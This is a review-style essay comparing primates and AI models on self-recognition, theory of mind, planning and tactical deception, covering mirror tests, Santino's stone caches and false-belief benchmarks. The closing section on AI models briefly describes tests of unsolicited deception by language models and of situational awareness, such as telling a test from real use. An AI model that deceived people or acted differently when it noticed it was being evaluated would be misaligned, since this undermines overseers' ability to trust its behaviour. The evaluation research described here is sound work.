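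Heyes (1994) suggested that the chimpanzees had touched the marks by accident. Drowsy animals groom less, so the chimpanzees would have touched their faces more often as the anaesthetic wore off, which was about when the researchers introduced the mirror. But Povinelli and colleagues (1997) found that chimpanzees touched the marked eyebrow and ear almost exclusively, and mostly soon after they saw the mirror. Accidental touches would have been as common on the unmarked side and would have increased gradually. Other researchers got the same result after marking chimpanzees without anaesthetic, so the objection now seems weak.

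### Apes that pass and monkeys that fail

In their review *Mirror self-recognition*, Anderson and Gallup accept that chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos recognise themselves. Researchers did not give the bonobos the mark test, so the evidence for them is that they used a mirror to inspect their own faces.

Many chimpanzees fail tests of self-recognition. When Povinelli and colleagues (1993) tested 92 captive chimpanzees, only one of the 46 aged 2 to 6 recognised itself, and success was most common between 8 and 15. Other researchers have reported success at about 2½, so the usual age is uncertain. Upbringing also matters, since chimpanzees that grew up alone in a laboratory showed no signs of self-recognition. In another study, eight of 12 chimpanzees reacted the same way when retested after eight years.

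Gorillas have usually failed the mirror test, which is puzzling because they are more closely related to humans than orangutans are, and orangutans have passed it. In two experiments, gorillas took a keen interest in marks on their wrists but ignored those on their heads, so a lack of interest in marks does not explain their failure. However, Koko, a gorilla that had learned signs from American Sign Language, touched a marked spot on her head almost 50 times in front of a mirror and almost never when researchers had only pretended to mark it. Anderson and Gallup conclude that some gorillas may be able to recognize themselves. Gibbons have failed even when researchers marked them with cake icing, which they love.

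Researchers have ruled out several explanations for why monkeys fail mirror tests. Gallup and colleagues note that monkeys have failed after years with a mirror, and after growing up with one. Because monkeys might find eye contact threatening, researchers also angled two mirrors so that a monkey could not meet its own gaze, but monkeys still failed. Lack of interest in marks does not explain the failures either, since monkeys touch marks they can see directly. *Wild recognition* (2025) similarly reports that wild baboons touched laser spots on their limbs but did not use a mirror to find spots on their faces.

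An experiment by Menzel and colleagues (1985) suggests that monkeys do not connect their reflection with their own movements. Chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys had to reach around a barrier for hidden food while watching their hand in a mirror. The chimpanzees did this easily, but the monkeys threatened the hand in the mirror as if it belonged to another monkey. The monkeys might have no concept of themselves, as Gallup believes, or they might have one but be unable to work out how a mirror image relates to the body they feel.

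### Monkeys that learned to pass

Chang, Gong and colleagues (2015) tried to teach rhesus monkeys this connection. They sat each monkey in front of a mirror, shone a skin-irritating laser on its face, and gave it food for touching the spot. After up to 38 days of training, the monkeys also touched spots they could see in the mirror but could not feel, and five of the seven began using the mirror to look at themselves. Gong told Live Science that a monkey's brain has the "hardware" for self-recognition but needs "software" from training.

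Anderson and Gallup call the monkeys' behavior a simulation of self-recognition. They compare it to teaching someone the answers to an intelligence test, which raises the score without making the person more intelligent. The monkeys had learned to touch laser spots for food, and they touched spots on the cage wall as readily as those on their bodies. Anderson and Gallup also saw nothing in the videos like the careful way chimpanzees inspect the inside of their mouths.

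The same team's next experiment, *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (2017), addresses part of this criticism. The monkeys learned to touch a spot of light, visible only in the mirror, on a board beside them. The researchers did not train them to touch their faces. When the light later fell on their faces, all three monkeys touched the spot. They also passed the mark test in their home cages and used the mirror there to inspect their genitals, without having been rewarded for doing so.

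These monkeys had learned how positions in the mirror correspond to places they could reach, and they applied this to their own faces, which is more than a trained response to a mark. This suggests that monkeys fail partly because they do not understand mirrors well enough, in which case an untrained monkey's failure is weak evidence that it has no sense of self. It does not settle whether the trained monkeys already had a concept of themselves or acquired one. Only three monkeys took part, though *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, by another team, reports similar behaviour in one Japanese macaque. Anderson and Gallup suggest giving trained monkeys Menzel's reaching problem. They also suggest removing the mirror for a while, because monkeys that have become used to their reflection often start threatening it again when the mirror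 returns.

### Does theory of mind depend on self-recognition?

Gallup (1982) proposed that theory of mind is a by-product of self-awareness, because an animal that can think about its own experience can use it to work out what another is experiencing. Gallup and colleagues give the example of holding a door open for someone carrying a large box because you remember being unable to open one with your hands full. On this view, a species that cannot recognise itself should be unable to take account of what others know or to deceive them intentionally.

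Gallup and colleagues cite research in which toddlers who recognised themselves were more likely to comfort or help their mothers when the mothers pretended to be upset. But these toddlers were 18 to 24 months old, an age when children improve quickly at many things, so age could explain the link. The experiment with see-through and opaque barriers fits the proposal better, because apes seemed to use their own experience of a barrier to predict what a person behind it would do.

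Rhesus macaques are the main evidence against Gallup's proposal that theory of mind requires self-recognition. Without training, they fail the mark test of self-recognition, yet they appear to have some basic theory of mind. They prefer to steal grapes from a person who cannot see them, and they seem to expect a person who knows where an object is to reach for it there.

Gallup could reply that macaques follow rules about faces and eyes without understanding what anyone sees. He could also reply that macaques are self-aware but the mirror test fails to detect it, as the training experiments suggest. If so, failing the test would not show that a species lacks self-awareness, and his proposal would no longer predict which species have a theory of mind. The macaque results therefore count against a close link between theory of mind and *mirror* self-recognition, though not against a link with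 self-awareness in a broader sense.

Chimpanzees, by contrast, recognise themselves but have repeatedly failed tests in which the right choice depended on what someone falsely believed. Gallup could still say that self-awareness is necessary for understanding beliefs but not enough. A more direct test would compare chimpanzees that pass the mark test with chimpanzees of the same age that fail it. If self-recognition is linked to understanding other minds, those that pass should be better at judging what others see and know.

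### Saving a tool for later

Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from two suitable tools and six useless ones. The ape had to carry its choice to another room, because caretakers removed anything it left behind. An hour later it could return and use the tool.

The apes took suitable tools and brought them back more often than expected by chance, but they failed on many trials. One bonobo and one orangutan also succeeded when they had to wait overnight. In another test, apes succeeded even though they could not see the apparatus when they chose, so seeing it had not prompted their choice.

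Osvath and Osvath (2008) tested whether two chimpanzees and an orangutan would give up something they wanted now for a tool they would need later. The tool was a hose that worked as a straw for drinking fruit soup, which the apes could get about an hour after choosing. They usually chose the hose even when they could have had a grape instead. When offered a set of unfamiliar objects, they also tended to choose the only one that would work as a straw.

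Critics object that the apes may have learned to value the tool without imagining its future use. Seed and Dickerson explain in *Future thinking* that the apes had already used the tool to get food from an apparatus that stayed in one place, so the future they had to prepare for was the same as the past. A simple model of learning shows how this could work. Each time an ape gets food with the tool, the tool's value *V* moves a fraction α of the way towards the value of the food, *R*:

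new *V* = *V* + α(*R* − *V*).

If the tool starts with no value, its value after *n* uses is *R*[1 − (1 − α)^*n*]. If the soup's value to an ape, *R*, is three grapes and α is 0.1, the hose is worth about 2.6 grapes after 20 uses, so the ape will take it instead of one grape without thinking about the future. Lind (2018) simulated a more complete learning model and reproduced the main results of Mulcahy and Call's experiment.

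The result of one of Osvath and Osvath's controls is hard to explain by value alone. After an ape had taken the hose, the researchers offered the same choice again, and the ape tended to take the grape. If a hose were simply worth 2.6 grapes, the ape should have taken a second hose. However, it might have learned during training that one hose is enough.

*An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (2018) notes that the apes also often lost their tools because they did not hide them from competitors or put them somewhere safe. An ape that imagined needing the tool would have a reason to protect it. The paper does describe an orangutan that put a tool away, but this is only one animal.

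Dufour and Sterck (2008) found that chimpanzees could save a tool for later use but not an object they would later exchange with a person for food. Neither foresight nor learned association easily explains this difference. An ape that can imagine using a tool in an hour should also be able to imagine a trade, and an ape that saves whatever has brought it food should have saved the object, because the researchers had trained the chimpanzees extensively to exchange it. Osvath and Persson (2013) repeated the experiment and found that apes could save an object for a later exchange. Bourjade and colleagues (2014) then reported that bonobos and orangutans planned for an exchange but chimpanzees did not.

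Someone who fails to prepare for a task can still be capable of foresight. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, gave 4- and 5-year-olds and adults a problem that needed two tools. Even the adults often did not pick out both tools before they started, though they went on to solve the problem.

Planning a sequence of steps need not involve foresight of this kind. Voelter and Call gave apes and children a puzzle that required moving a reward past traps. Younger apes and 5-year-olds planned up to two moves ahead, while 4-year-olds planned only one. Tecwyn et al. (2012) found that two of three orangutans could solve a similar puzzle, but they might have done so by following a few simple rules about the ends of the tube, so an animal may choose the right first move without picturing the moves that follow.

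### One exit or two

The forked-tube test avoids the problem of a tool's learned value because the ape does not have to save a tool, only hold a hand under each exit. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2016) found that apes usually cover only one exit, while most 4-year-olds cover both.

Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) sum up this experiment and two later ones in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* They had tested five chimpanzees, five orangutans and four monkeys. Three of the chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits at some point without having seen anyone do it. All five went back to covering one, which they would have had no reason to do if they had understood why covering both always works.

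*Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018) tested whether chimpanzees find it difficult simply to cover two tube exits at once. When the researchers dropped a reward down each tube, the chimpanzees covered both exits in only 24.4% of trials, so they found it hard even when nothing was uncertain. When a single reward could fall from either tube, they covered both exits in only 3.4% of trials. Redshaw and Suddendorf conclude that the difficulty is at least partly mental. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because two rewards also give an ape more reason to use two hands.

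In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023) replaced catching with an action they had already taught the chimpanzees. Two pieces of food lay on separate platforms, and a person dropped a stone that would tip one platform and send its food out of reach. A chimpanzee could prevent this by holding the platform steady. The 15 chimpanzees held both platforms in 73% of trials when the stone came down a forked tube and could hit either one, compared with 49% when it came down a straight tube over one platform.

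The difference suggests that the chimpanzees took the uncertainty into account. Redshaw and Suddendorf object that the chimpanzees held both platforms half the time even when only one was in danger. On their first trial, seven held both with the straight tube and eight with the forked one. The forked tube also had an exit above each piece of food, which may have drawn attention to both. A chimpanzee could then protect both because it wanted both, without thinking that the stone might go left or right. In *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues accept that the exits may have drawn attention to both platforms, but point to an earlier experiment without this problem. They add that chimpanzees failed another test, in which they had to choose between a cup that must contain food and one that only might.

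The strongest result so far comes from Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues in *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (2026). They fixed a tube shaped like an upside-down U to the bars of the enclosure. The ends were lower and further apart than in earlier versions, and the chimpanzees could hold on to the tube, so using two hands may have been more comfortable. Nobody had taught them to cover both ends. Each of 21 chimpanzees had 18 trials alone, then took part in pairs, then had another 18 alone.

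| Chimpanzees that covered both ends | First trials alone | Last trials alone |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one trial | 11 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| In at least half of the trials | 4 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| In every trial | 1 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

Twelve of the chimpanzees had taken part in the platform experiment, but most of the other nine also covered both ends at some point, so that earlier experience does not explain the result. The researchers found no sign that the chimpanzees improved just by repeating the task, and suggested that competing with a partner increased their motivation.

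Unlike the earlier apes, several of these chimpanzees kept using two hands, which makes it much harder to maintain that apes can imagine only one outcome. But Warren and colleagues point out that a chimpanzee might reach for both ends just because food comes out of them, without thinking about where the next piece will fall. This matters because chimpanzees in the platform experiment often used two hands when one would do. The U-shaped tube needs a similar control, such as a version with one end visibly blocked. If the chimpanzee still covers both ends, it is probably not preparing for two possibilities.

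According to one proposal, foresight and theory of mind both depend on understanding that a representation can differ from reality. If so, chimpanzees that cover both exits of the forked tube should also understand false beliefs. The chimpanzees in the 2026 experiment did not take a false-belief test, but chimpanzees in other studies have mostly failed false-belief tests that required a choice. This could mean that the two abilities are separate, or that covering both exits does not require understanding that representations can differ from reality. Turan-Kucuk and Kibbe (2024) found that 3-year-olds fail the forked-tube test mainly because they have trouble thinking of possible plans, not possible events, which would make the test less like a false-belief test.

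### Birds, fish and the comparison across species

Some birds and fish do as well as apes on similar tests, and face similar objections. Raby and colleagues (2007) found that scrub-jays stored more food in a compartment where they had gone without breakfast than in one where they had been fed, but they may just have linked the first compartment with hunger. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) reported that ravens saved both a tool and a token for later use, though Lind's learning model reproduces this result too. New Caledonian crows are harder to explain in this way. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues showed crows one of two apparatuses and let them choose a tool five minutes later. The crows took the tool that fitted and ignored another that had been useful before, so they weren't just taking whatever had brought them food, although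 they might have learned which tool goes with which apparatus. Kohda and colleagues (2019) put a brown mark on the throats of four cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off other fish, and three scraped their throats after looking in a mirror. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022), all 14 new fish did so, but not when the mark was blue or green. Critics suspect that the injected mark itched and that the sight of something like a parasite set off the scraping. But the fish did not scrape when they saw the same mark on another fish, which counts against the parasite explanation.

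Among primates, the clearest separation is in rhesus macaques, which take account of what others see but do not recognise themselves without training. No primate species is known to recognise itself without taking account of what others see, but most species have not taken enough of the tests to tell. *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* found that bonobos also control what a competitor sees, making their choices less visible to a competitor than to a partner. A dash in the table means that there is little or no evidence from these kinds of experiment.

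| Species | Recognises itself in a mirror | Takes account of what others see or know | Understands false beliefs | Hides from competitors | Saves objects using foresight | Prepares for two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, aged 4 to 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chimpanzee | Yes, but not every individual | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Bonobo | Yes, from self-inspection | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | – |
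| Orangutan | Yes | – | Disputed | – | Disputed | No, in five animals |
| Gorilla | Disputed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gibbon | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| Rhesus macaque | Not without training; disputed after it | Yes | Disputed | Yes | – | – |
| Capuchin, spider monkey and baboon | No | – | – | – | – | No, in four animals |
| Raven | – | – | – | – | Disputed | – |
| Cleaner wrasse | Disputed | – | – | – | – | – |

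## Observations of primates deceiving and planning outside experiments

Experiments show only how apes and monkeys behave in situations that researchers set up. People who watch primates for years have seen them mislead each other without prompting, and one zoo chimpanzee seems to have prepared a deception in advance. These reports suggest that both monkeys and apes use tactical deception, but few are good evidence that the deceiver considered what another animal thought.

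### Collecting reports from primatologists

Animals that live together would soon learn to ignore one that misled them often, so deception is probably rare and subtle. A researcher may see only a few cases in years of fieldwork and hesitate to publish them. Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists to find out whether such cases formed a pattern (*Tactical deception in primates*, 1988).

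They asked for cases in which an animal used a behaviour from its normal repertoire in an unusual context, so that a familiar animal was likely to misinterpret it, to the first animal's advantage. The misleading use also had to be rarer than the honest one. They kept all 75 reports they received, including doubtful ones, and added a few that others had already published.

The primatologist Hans Kummer reported watching a female hamadryas baboon take 20 minutes to shift about two metres, still seated, until she was behind a rock. There she groomed a young male, behaviour the group's leader often did not tolerate. From his resting place, the leader could see her back and the top of her head but not her arms or the young male.

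Whiten and Byrne saw a young baboon approach an adult female that was feeding on a patch of loosened turf. She did not threaten it, but it screamed as if she had attacked. An adult male ran towards them, the female retreated, and the young baboon ate. The same thing happened twice more within ten minutes.

In the third report, from Frans Plooij, a chimpanzee was alone when someone opened a box of bananas from a distance. As a second chimpanzee approached, the first closed the box, walked away and sat down. The second left, hid behind a tree and watched until the first went back to the box, then took the bananas.

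### Did the deceivers think about other minds?

Whiten and Byrne thought that most of the reports clearly involved deceit, but that most left it uncertain whether the deceiver had taken account of another animal's mind. They considered Kummer's report unusually good evidence. The female seems to have adjusted her position to what the leader could see, rather than simply moving until she could no longer see him.

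The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in a commentary published with the article, was not convinced even by cases like this. He argued that an animal might understand that an object can block a line between two animals without having any idea of seeing as a mental state. In any case, the female needed to consider only what the leader could see, not what he believed. In experiments, chimpanzees also consider what others can see.

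The young baboon's screams look more like an attempt to create a false belief. In this and two similar cases, it screamed only when possible helpers were nearby but out of sight, so they could not tell that nobody had attacked it. But the sociologist John Baldwin pointed out in his commentary that animals can learn such tactics by accident. The young baboon might once have screamed from fear, got food as a result, and then screamed again in similar situations.

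### Which species deceive

The table shows how many of Whiten and Byrne's kinds of deception had been reported in each group of primates, and how many researchers studying that group had received the questionnaire. The 13 kinds included hiding from view, suppressing a call, leading others away from food and turning an attacker against a third animal.

| Group | Researchers who received the questionnaire | Kinds of deception reported |
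|---|---|---|
| Baboons, macaques, guenons and their relatives | 59 | 13 |
| Chimpanzees | 12 | 9 |
| Gorillas | 10 | 2 |
| Howler monkeys, sakis and their relatives | 3 | 2 |
| Lemurs and other prosimians | 7 | 0 |
| Marmosets and tamarins | 7 | 0 |
| Colobus monkeys, langurs and their relatives | 6 | 0 |
| Gibbons | 5 | 0 |
| Orangutans | 2 | 0 |

Baboons and their relatives have the longest list, perhaps partly because so many people study them. The difference between chimpanzees and gorillas is harder to explain this way, since similar numbers of researchers received the questionnaire. But all the chimpanzee reports came from captive animals or from wild ones that people fed, which are easier to watch closely. Gorillas also live in small, stable groups, where deception may be of little use.

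Whiten and Byrne later compiled a larger catalogue. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (Byrne and Whiten, 1992) adjusted for how much researchers had studied each group. It found unusually high levels of deception in baboons and especially in chimpanzees and bonobos, and no evidence of it in lemurs and their close relatives. Reports that implied an understanding of others' mental states came mainly from great apes. That fits the experiments, in which apes have done better than monkeys on some tests of false belief, but it may partly reflect the observers. In 1988, Whiten and Byrne had asked whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists keen to find cleverness.

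### Deception and brain size

Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp used the catalogue to test whether primates with a larger neocortex, the outer layer that makes up most of the human brain, deceive more often. *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004) reports that these primates do. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor the size of the social group had a significant effect. The analysis covered 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*.

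Byrne and Corp controlled for how much observers had studied each species. Without this correction, a species with 20 reports from 40 studies would seem ten times as deceptive as one with two reports from four studies, although the rate per study is the same. But counting studies or hours cannot fully correct for differences in what observers were looking for. Someone who records which plants a monkey eats may miss a deception that a specialist in social behaviour would notice.

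The result also depends on what else the analysis includes. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) analysed 24 species, using the catalogue and some later reports. They measured research effort by the number of scientific papers on each species. They scored cooperation by giving each species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. More cooperative species had higher rates of deception, perhaps because an animal that helps only helpful partners can be exploited by one that merely seems helpful.

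Neocortex size no longer had a significant effect once cooperation was taken into account, but it may still have one. For wild and other free-ranging animals, the estimated effect was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.63, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 2.1. This range includes zero, but also effects more than twice as large as the estimate.

Even a firm link between neocortex size and deception would not show whether deception is a separate ability. Primate species with more reports of deception also tend to score higher on other measures of intelligence, so a larger neocortex may improve learning in general. Byrne and Corp suggest that complex deception depends on fast learning and extensive social knowledge, neither of which requires theory of mind.

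Baboons have failed mirror tests, yet they are among the primates with the highest rates of reported deception, so tactical deception does not seem to require mirror self-recognition. This does not refute Gallup's claim that *intentional* deception requires self-awareness, because the baboons may have learned their tactics without intending to mislead anyone.

### Santino's stones

Most of these deceptions worked immediately, so the animals did not have to plan far ahead. The best-known case that seems to combine deception with planning is that of Santino, a male chimpanzee born in 1978. He lived at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, where his outdoor enclosure was an island in a moat.

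*Spontaneous planning for future stone throwing by a male chimpanzee* (Osvath, 2009) describes about ten years of behaviour by a chimpanzee named Santino. He had rarely thrown stones in his first years as the dominant male, but in June 1997 he began throwing many more at visitors. Keepers then found five piles of stones on the shore facing the visitors' area, and one keeper hid and watched him on the following mornings. On five consecutive days, according to The Local, Santino collected stones from the moat before the zoo opened, piled them up and threw them later in the day. In 1998, he also started breaking pieces off the island's concrete and adding them to the piles.

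Santino was calm when he gathered the stones and agitated when he threw them. This matters because some psychologists think only humans can prepare for a need or mood they are not currently in. Osvath concluded that Santino was planning for his later displays.

But nobody had seen how the gathering began. The animal cognition researcher Valérie Dufour suggested in Ghose's *Plotting chimps?* that Santino might at first have grabbed whatever stone was nearest, then gradually learned to pile stones on that side of the island. Dominant male chimpanzees often throw things at visitors (Balter, 2012, *Stone-Throwing Chimp Thinks Ahead*), so only the preparation needs a special explanation. Santino gathered stones calmly, which shows that gathering was not just the start of a display, but he could also have performed a learned habit calmly. Osvath and Karvonen (2012) reply in *Spontaneous Innovation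 for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* that such learning does not easily explain why he made his own projectiles hours before using them.

### The hay heaps

In 2010, Osvath and Karvonen set out to record how the throwing began in a new season. Before the zoo opened to the public, it occasionally admitted groups with a guide who knew about the stones. On the first day, Santino broke off some concrete and displayed aggressively three times. Each time, the guide moved the group back and Santino did not throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he walked slowly towards it with two pieces of concrete in his hand. He picked an apple out of the water, took a bite, kept walking and suddenly threw.

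The next day, he again displayed twice, and the group backed away both times. After the group left, he carried a heap of hay out of the indoor enclosure, put it about eight metres from the visitors' area and placed projectiles under it. When the group came back an hour later, he was sitting beside the hay, and he threw one of the hidden projectiles without displaying first. He then threw two more from behind a log. After the group left again, he hid another two under the hay and threw them when it returned.

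Neither the researchers nor the keepers had ever seen a heap of hay on the island before. Over the season, they watched Santino hide projectiles four times, always after visitors had left. They also collected the projectiles left at the end of each day, 46 in all: 15 under hay, 18 behind logs, two behind a rock and 11 in plain view. Santino displayed before seven of the eight throws or attempted throws with visible projectiles, but before none of the eight with hidden ones.

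Osvath and Karvonen think the chimpanzee hid the projectiles to deceive visitors who had not yet arrived. They think he was preparing for a new situation, because visitors had never before stood close to projectiles they could not see. He may have imagined it by combining memories of visitors backing away with what he knew about hay. They do not think this required theory of mind, since he could have relied on what visitors could see from where they stood and how they usually behaved.

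The season's totals are less important to this argument than they appear. The researchers calculated that 35 of 46 projectiles would very rarely be hidden by chance, but they counted each projectile as a separate decision, even though Santino could put down several at once and was active on only seven days. More importantly, once the first heap had let him throw at visitors from close range, he could have learned to repeat it. Only the first heap, a single event, is evidence that he invented the deception in advance.

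That heap might have been an accident. Santino sometimes took hay outside to rest on, but normally to a sheltered place by the door, about 22 metres from the centre of the island. That day he did so only after he had made the heap. Carrying hay to the shore and immediately putting projectiles under it looks deliberate, but he may have wanted only to keep them together, or to sit on the hay beside them. The researchers could not check whether he would do the same in another season, because he injured his hip in 2011 and did not gather or throw stones that year.

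### How to test planned deception

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth, a critic of the claims about Santino, proposed giving him hay and putting some of it in places where it would not block visitors' view, according to Balter. If he used whichever heap was nearest, he would probably not be thinking about what visitors would see. If he moved hay to where it blocked their view, the case for planning would be stronger.

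A better experiment would use several chimpanzees with known histories and something safer than stones. For example, each chimpanzee could hide food under either an opaque or a transparent cover before a competitor arrived. Chimpanzees that plan to deceive should choose the opaque cover from the first trial, but only when they expect a competitor. This would extend the experiments in which chimpanzees hid their approach from a person who was already present.

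Whiten and Byrne describe another test, suggested by Frans de Waal. An experimenter leaves an ape alone in a room where it can do something forbidden that leaves traces. The prediction is that the ape will remove the traces before the experimenter comes back. This resembles the peeking test, except that the ape has to act before anyone asks a question. The experimenter would need to check that the ape does not tidy up when nobody is due to return.

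Such experiments would show whether other chimpanzees can do what Santino seems to have done. They would not by themselves show that deception and planning are parts of one ability, because a chimpanzee might use a general ability to plan for many purposes, including deceiving a competitor.

### The limits of anecdotes

Field reports are most useful for identifying behaviour that nobody had thought to test, especially when several observers independently describe the same tactic. For example, guenons, vervet monkeys and chimpanzees have all reportedly given false alarm calls to end a chase or fight. Researchers have since studied false alarms more systematically, and *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* examines how wild capuchin monkeys respond to them.

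Such reports are much less useful for estimating how often deception happens, because observers notice striking successes and rarely record similar behaviour that achieved nothing. One female baboon groomed a male holding an antelope carcass until he lay back, then snatched the meat and ran. To judge whether this was a coincidence, Whiten and Byrne suggest calculating how often she would have groomed him this way anyway. If she did so in one minute out of every 1,000, they say, the probability of a coincidence is one in 1,000.

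However, this is correct only if the observer chose the minute in advance. If observers watch 1,000 such minutes and report the most impressive one, the probability of at least one coincidence is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

Repeated behaviour is less likely to be a coincidence, but repetition also gives the animal more chances to learn. Jane Goodall saw a chimpanzee called Figan walk away from a feeding area, followed by the rest of his group, and return alone ten minutes later to eat bananas. She thought the first time might have been a coincidence, but he then did it again and again. He may have planned it from the start or learned from a lucky accident. Whiten and Byrne had asked their respondents how each tactic began, and even the most diligent could say almost nothing about its origin.

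Experiments can control what an animal has learned, but they often require training, which creates a similar problem, as it did with the masked trainer. When untrained animals succeed on their first attempt, as most did when hiding from a human competitor, their success is better evidence than success after long training or a single field report.

A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a species cannot deceive. Only three researchers who studied lemurs and other prosimians replied to Whiten and Byrne's questionnaire, and all three said they had seen no deception. If these animals do deceive, and one in three people who study them ever sees it, there is about a 30% chance that all three researchers would miss it. There was even less evidence for orangutans, because neither of the two orangutan researchers who received the questionnaire reported deception or said they had seen none.

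## Tests of the same abilities in AI models

Language models began to pass simple deception tests and simple story-based tests about beliefs in 2022 and 2023, and began to solve short planning problems in 2024. However, this order depends on which tests are used and how they are scored, and researchers have rarely tested the same models on all four abilities. Models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, but this does not show that the abilities depend on each other or develop at the same time.

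### Turning each ability into a test

Belief stories need the least adaptation. A researcher types in a hidden-object story and asks where Jill will look for her toy, or has the model finish the sentence "Jill will look for the toy in the". The researcher can also read the probability the model gives each next word, which shows how much more likely "drawer" is than "cupboard".

Researchers test deception by describing a situation in which misleading someone serves a goal, or by having the model play a game against another player. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts an output as deceptive if it contradicts information available to the model and would help the model carry out its instructions if someone believed it. Like the definition of tactical deception, this definition does not require the deceiver to think about beliefs.

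Language models can't take the mirror test, so researchers test self-recognition by asking a model which of two texts it wrote. They also test *situational awareness*, which *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines as knowing about oneself, drawing conclusions about one's situation and acting on them. For example, a model might have to tell whether a message comes from a member of the public or from a test.

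A common test of planning is Blocksworld, in which the model lists the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. It resembles the Tower of London puzzle. A plan is correct only if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal, so guessing very rarely succeeds.

### Belief stories and altered belief stories

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 false-belief tasks to several OpenAI models. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40%. Later models solved 70% and 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%.

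Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to theory-of-mind stories that should have changed the answers. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believes it is full of chocolate. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 chose the basket with 99% probability, though Mark had moved the cat himself.

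Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. A machine that can multiply 5 by 5 but not 213 by 261 has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. Kosinski replied that a few hand-picked examples cannot show how often a model fails, and that GPT-3.5 may have failed because it did not understand transparency.

He also made his own test much stricter. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the revised version published in a journal in 2024, each task has a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. Two questions follow each story, and a model solves the task only if it answers all 16 correctly.

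| Model | Original tasks and scoring | Revised tasks, all 16 answers required |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (January 2022 version) | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95% | 75% |

The strict scoring makes GPT-4's advance look more sudden than it may have been. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *q* and its errors are independent, it solves *q*^16 of the tasks. A model that solves 20% of the tasks would therefore answer about 90% of the questions correctly, and one that solves 75% would answer about 98%. These figures are rough because errors probably cluster in particular stories. Kosinski compares GPT-4 with 6-year-olds, but the children's scores come from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, and those children did not have to answer 16 questions to pass one task.

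*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people. All three models answered the ordinary false-belief stories almost perfectly, including GPT-3.5, which had solved only a fifth of Kosinski's revised tasks. The GPT models did badly on altered stories like Ullman's, but people also failed half of them. Failing an altered story is therefore weaker evidence against theory of mind than Ullman assumed.

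Strachan and colleagues also found an apparent double dissociation between GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B, which reflected different habits of answering rather than different abilities. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony and hints but worse on stories about social blunders, while LLaMA2-70B did the reverse. In one of these stories, Lisa insults her friend's new curtains, and the question is whether she knew they were new. GPT-4 usually answered such questions by saying that the story did not give enough information, but when the researchers asked which answer was more likely, it was right every time. LLaMA2-70B probably succeeded because it was biased towards answering that people do not know things, and the correct answer to these questions was always no.

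By 2026, leading models did too well on the standard stories for the scores to distinguish them. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini all got full marks on the Sally-Anne test. The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, because the models might have seen his originals in training. Claude got full marks on five of the seven kinds of alteration with step-by-step reasoning switched on, but 70% of the marks on the same five with it switched off.

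All the models mostly failed the other two kinds, in which the returning character could see where the object was. In one story, someone moves a flower from the top of a chest. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that the character would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the model needed to picture the room. It seems at least as likely that the model gave the usual answer because the story closely resembled a familiar one. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend testing for such learned associations with the kinds of controls that animal researchers use.

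Leading models still make many mistakes on questions about several people's beliefs. Some of these questions are easier than their wording suggests. If Amy, Ben and Carol all watched an object's last move together, the answer to where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is will be its actual location. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.5% of the four-person questions in one earlier test depended on four separate events. It introduced 1,000 new questions in which each added person's belief depends on a different event. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models had to respond without first reasoning step by step.

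| Model | One person's belief | Two people | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 62 | 59 | 33 | 36 |
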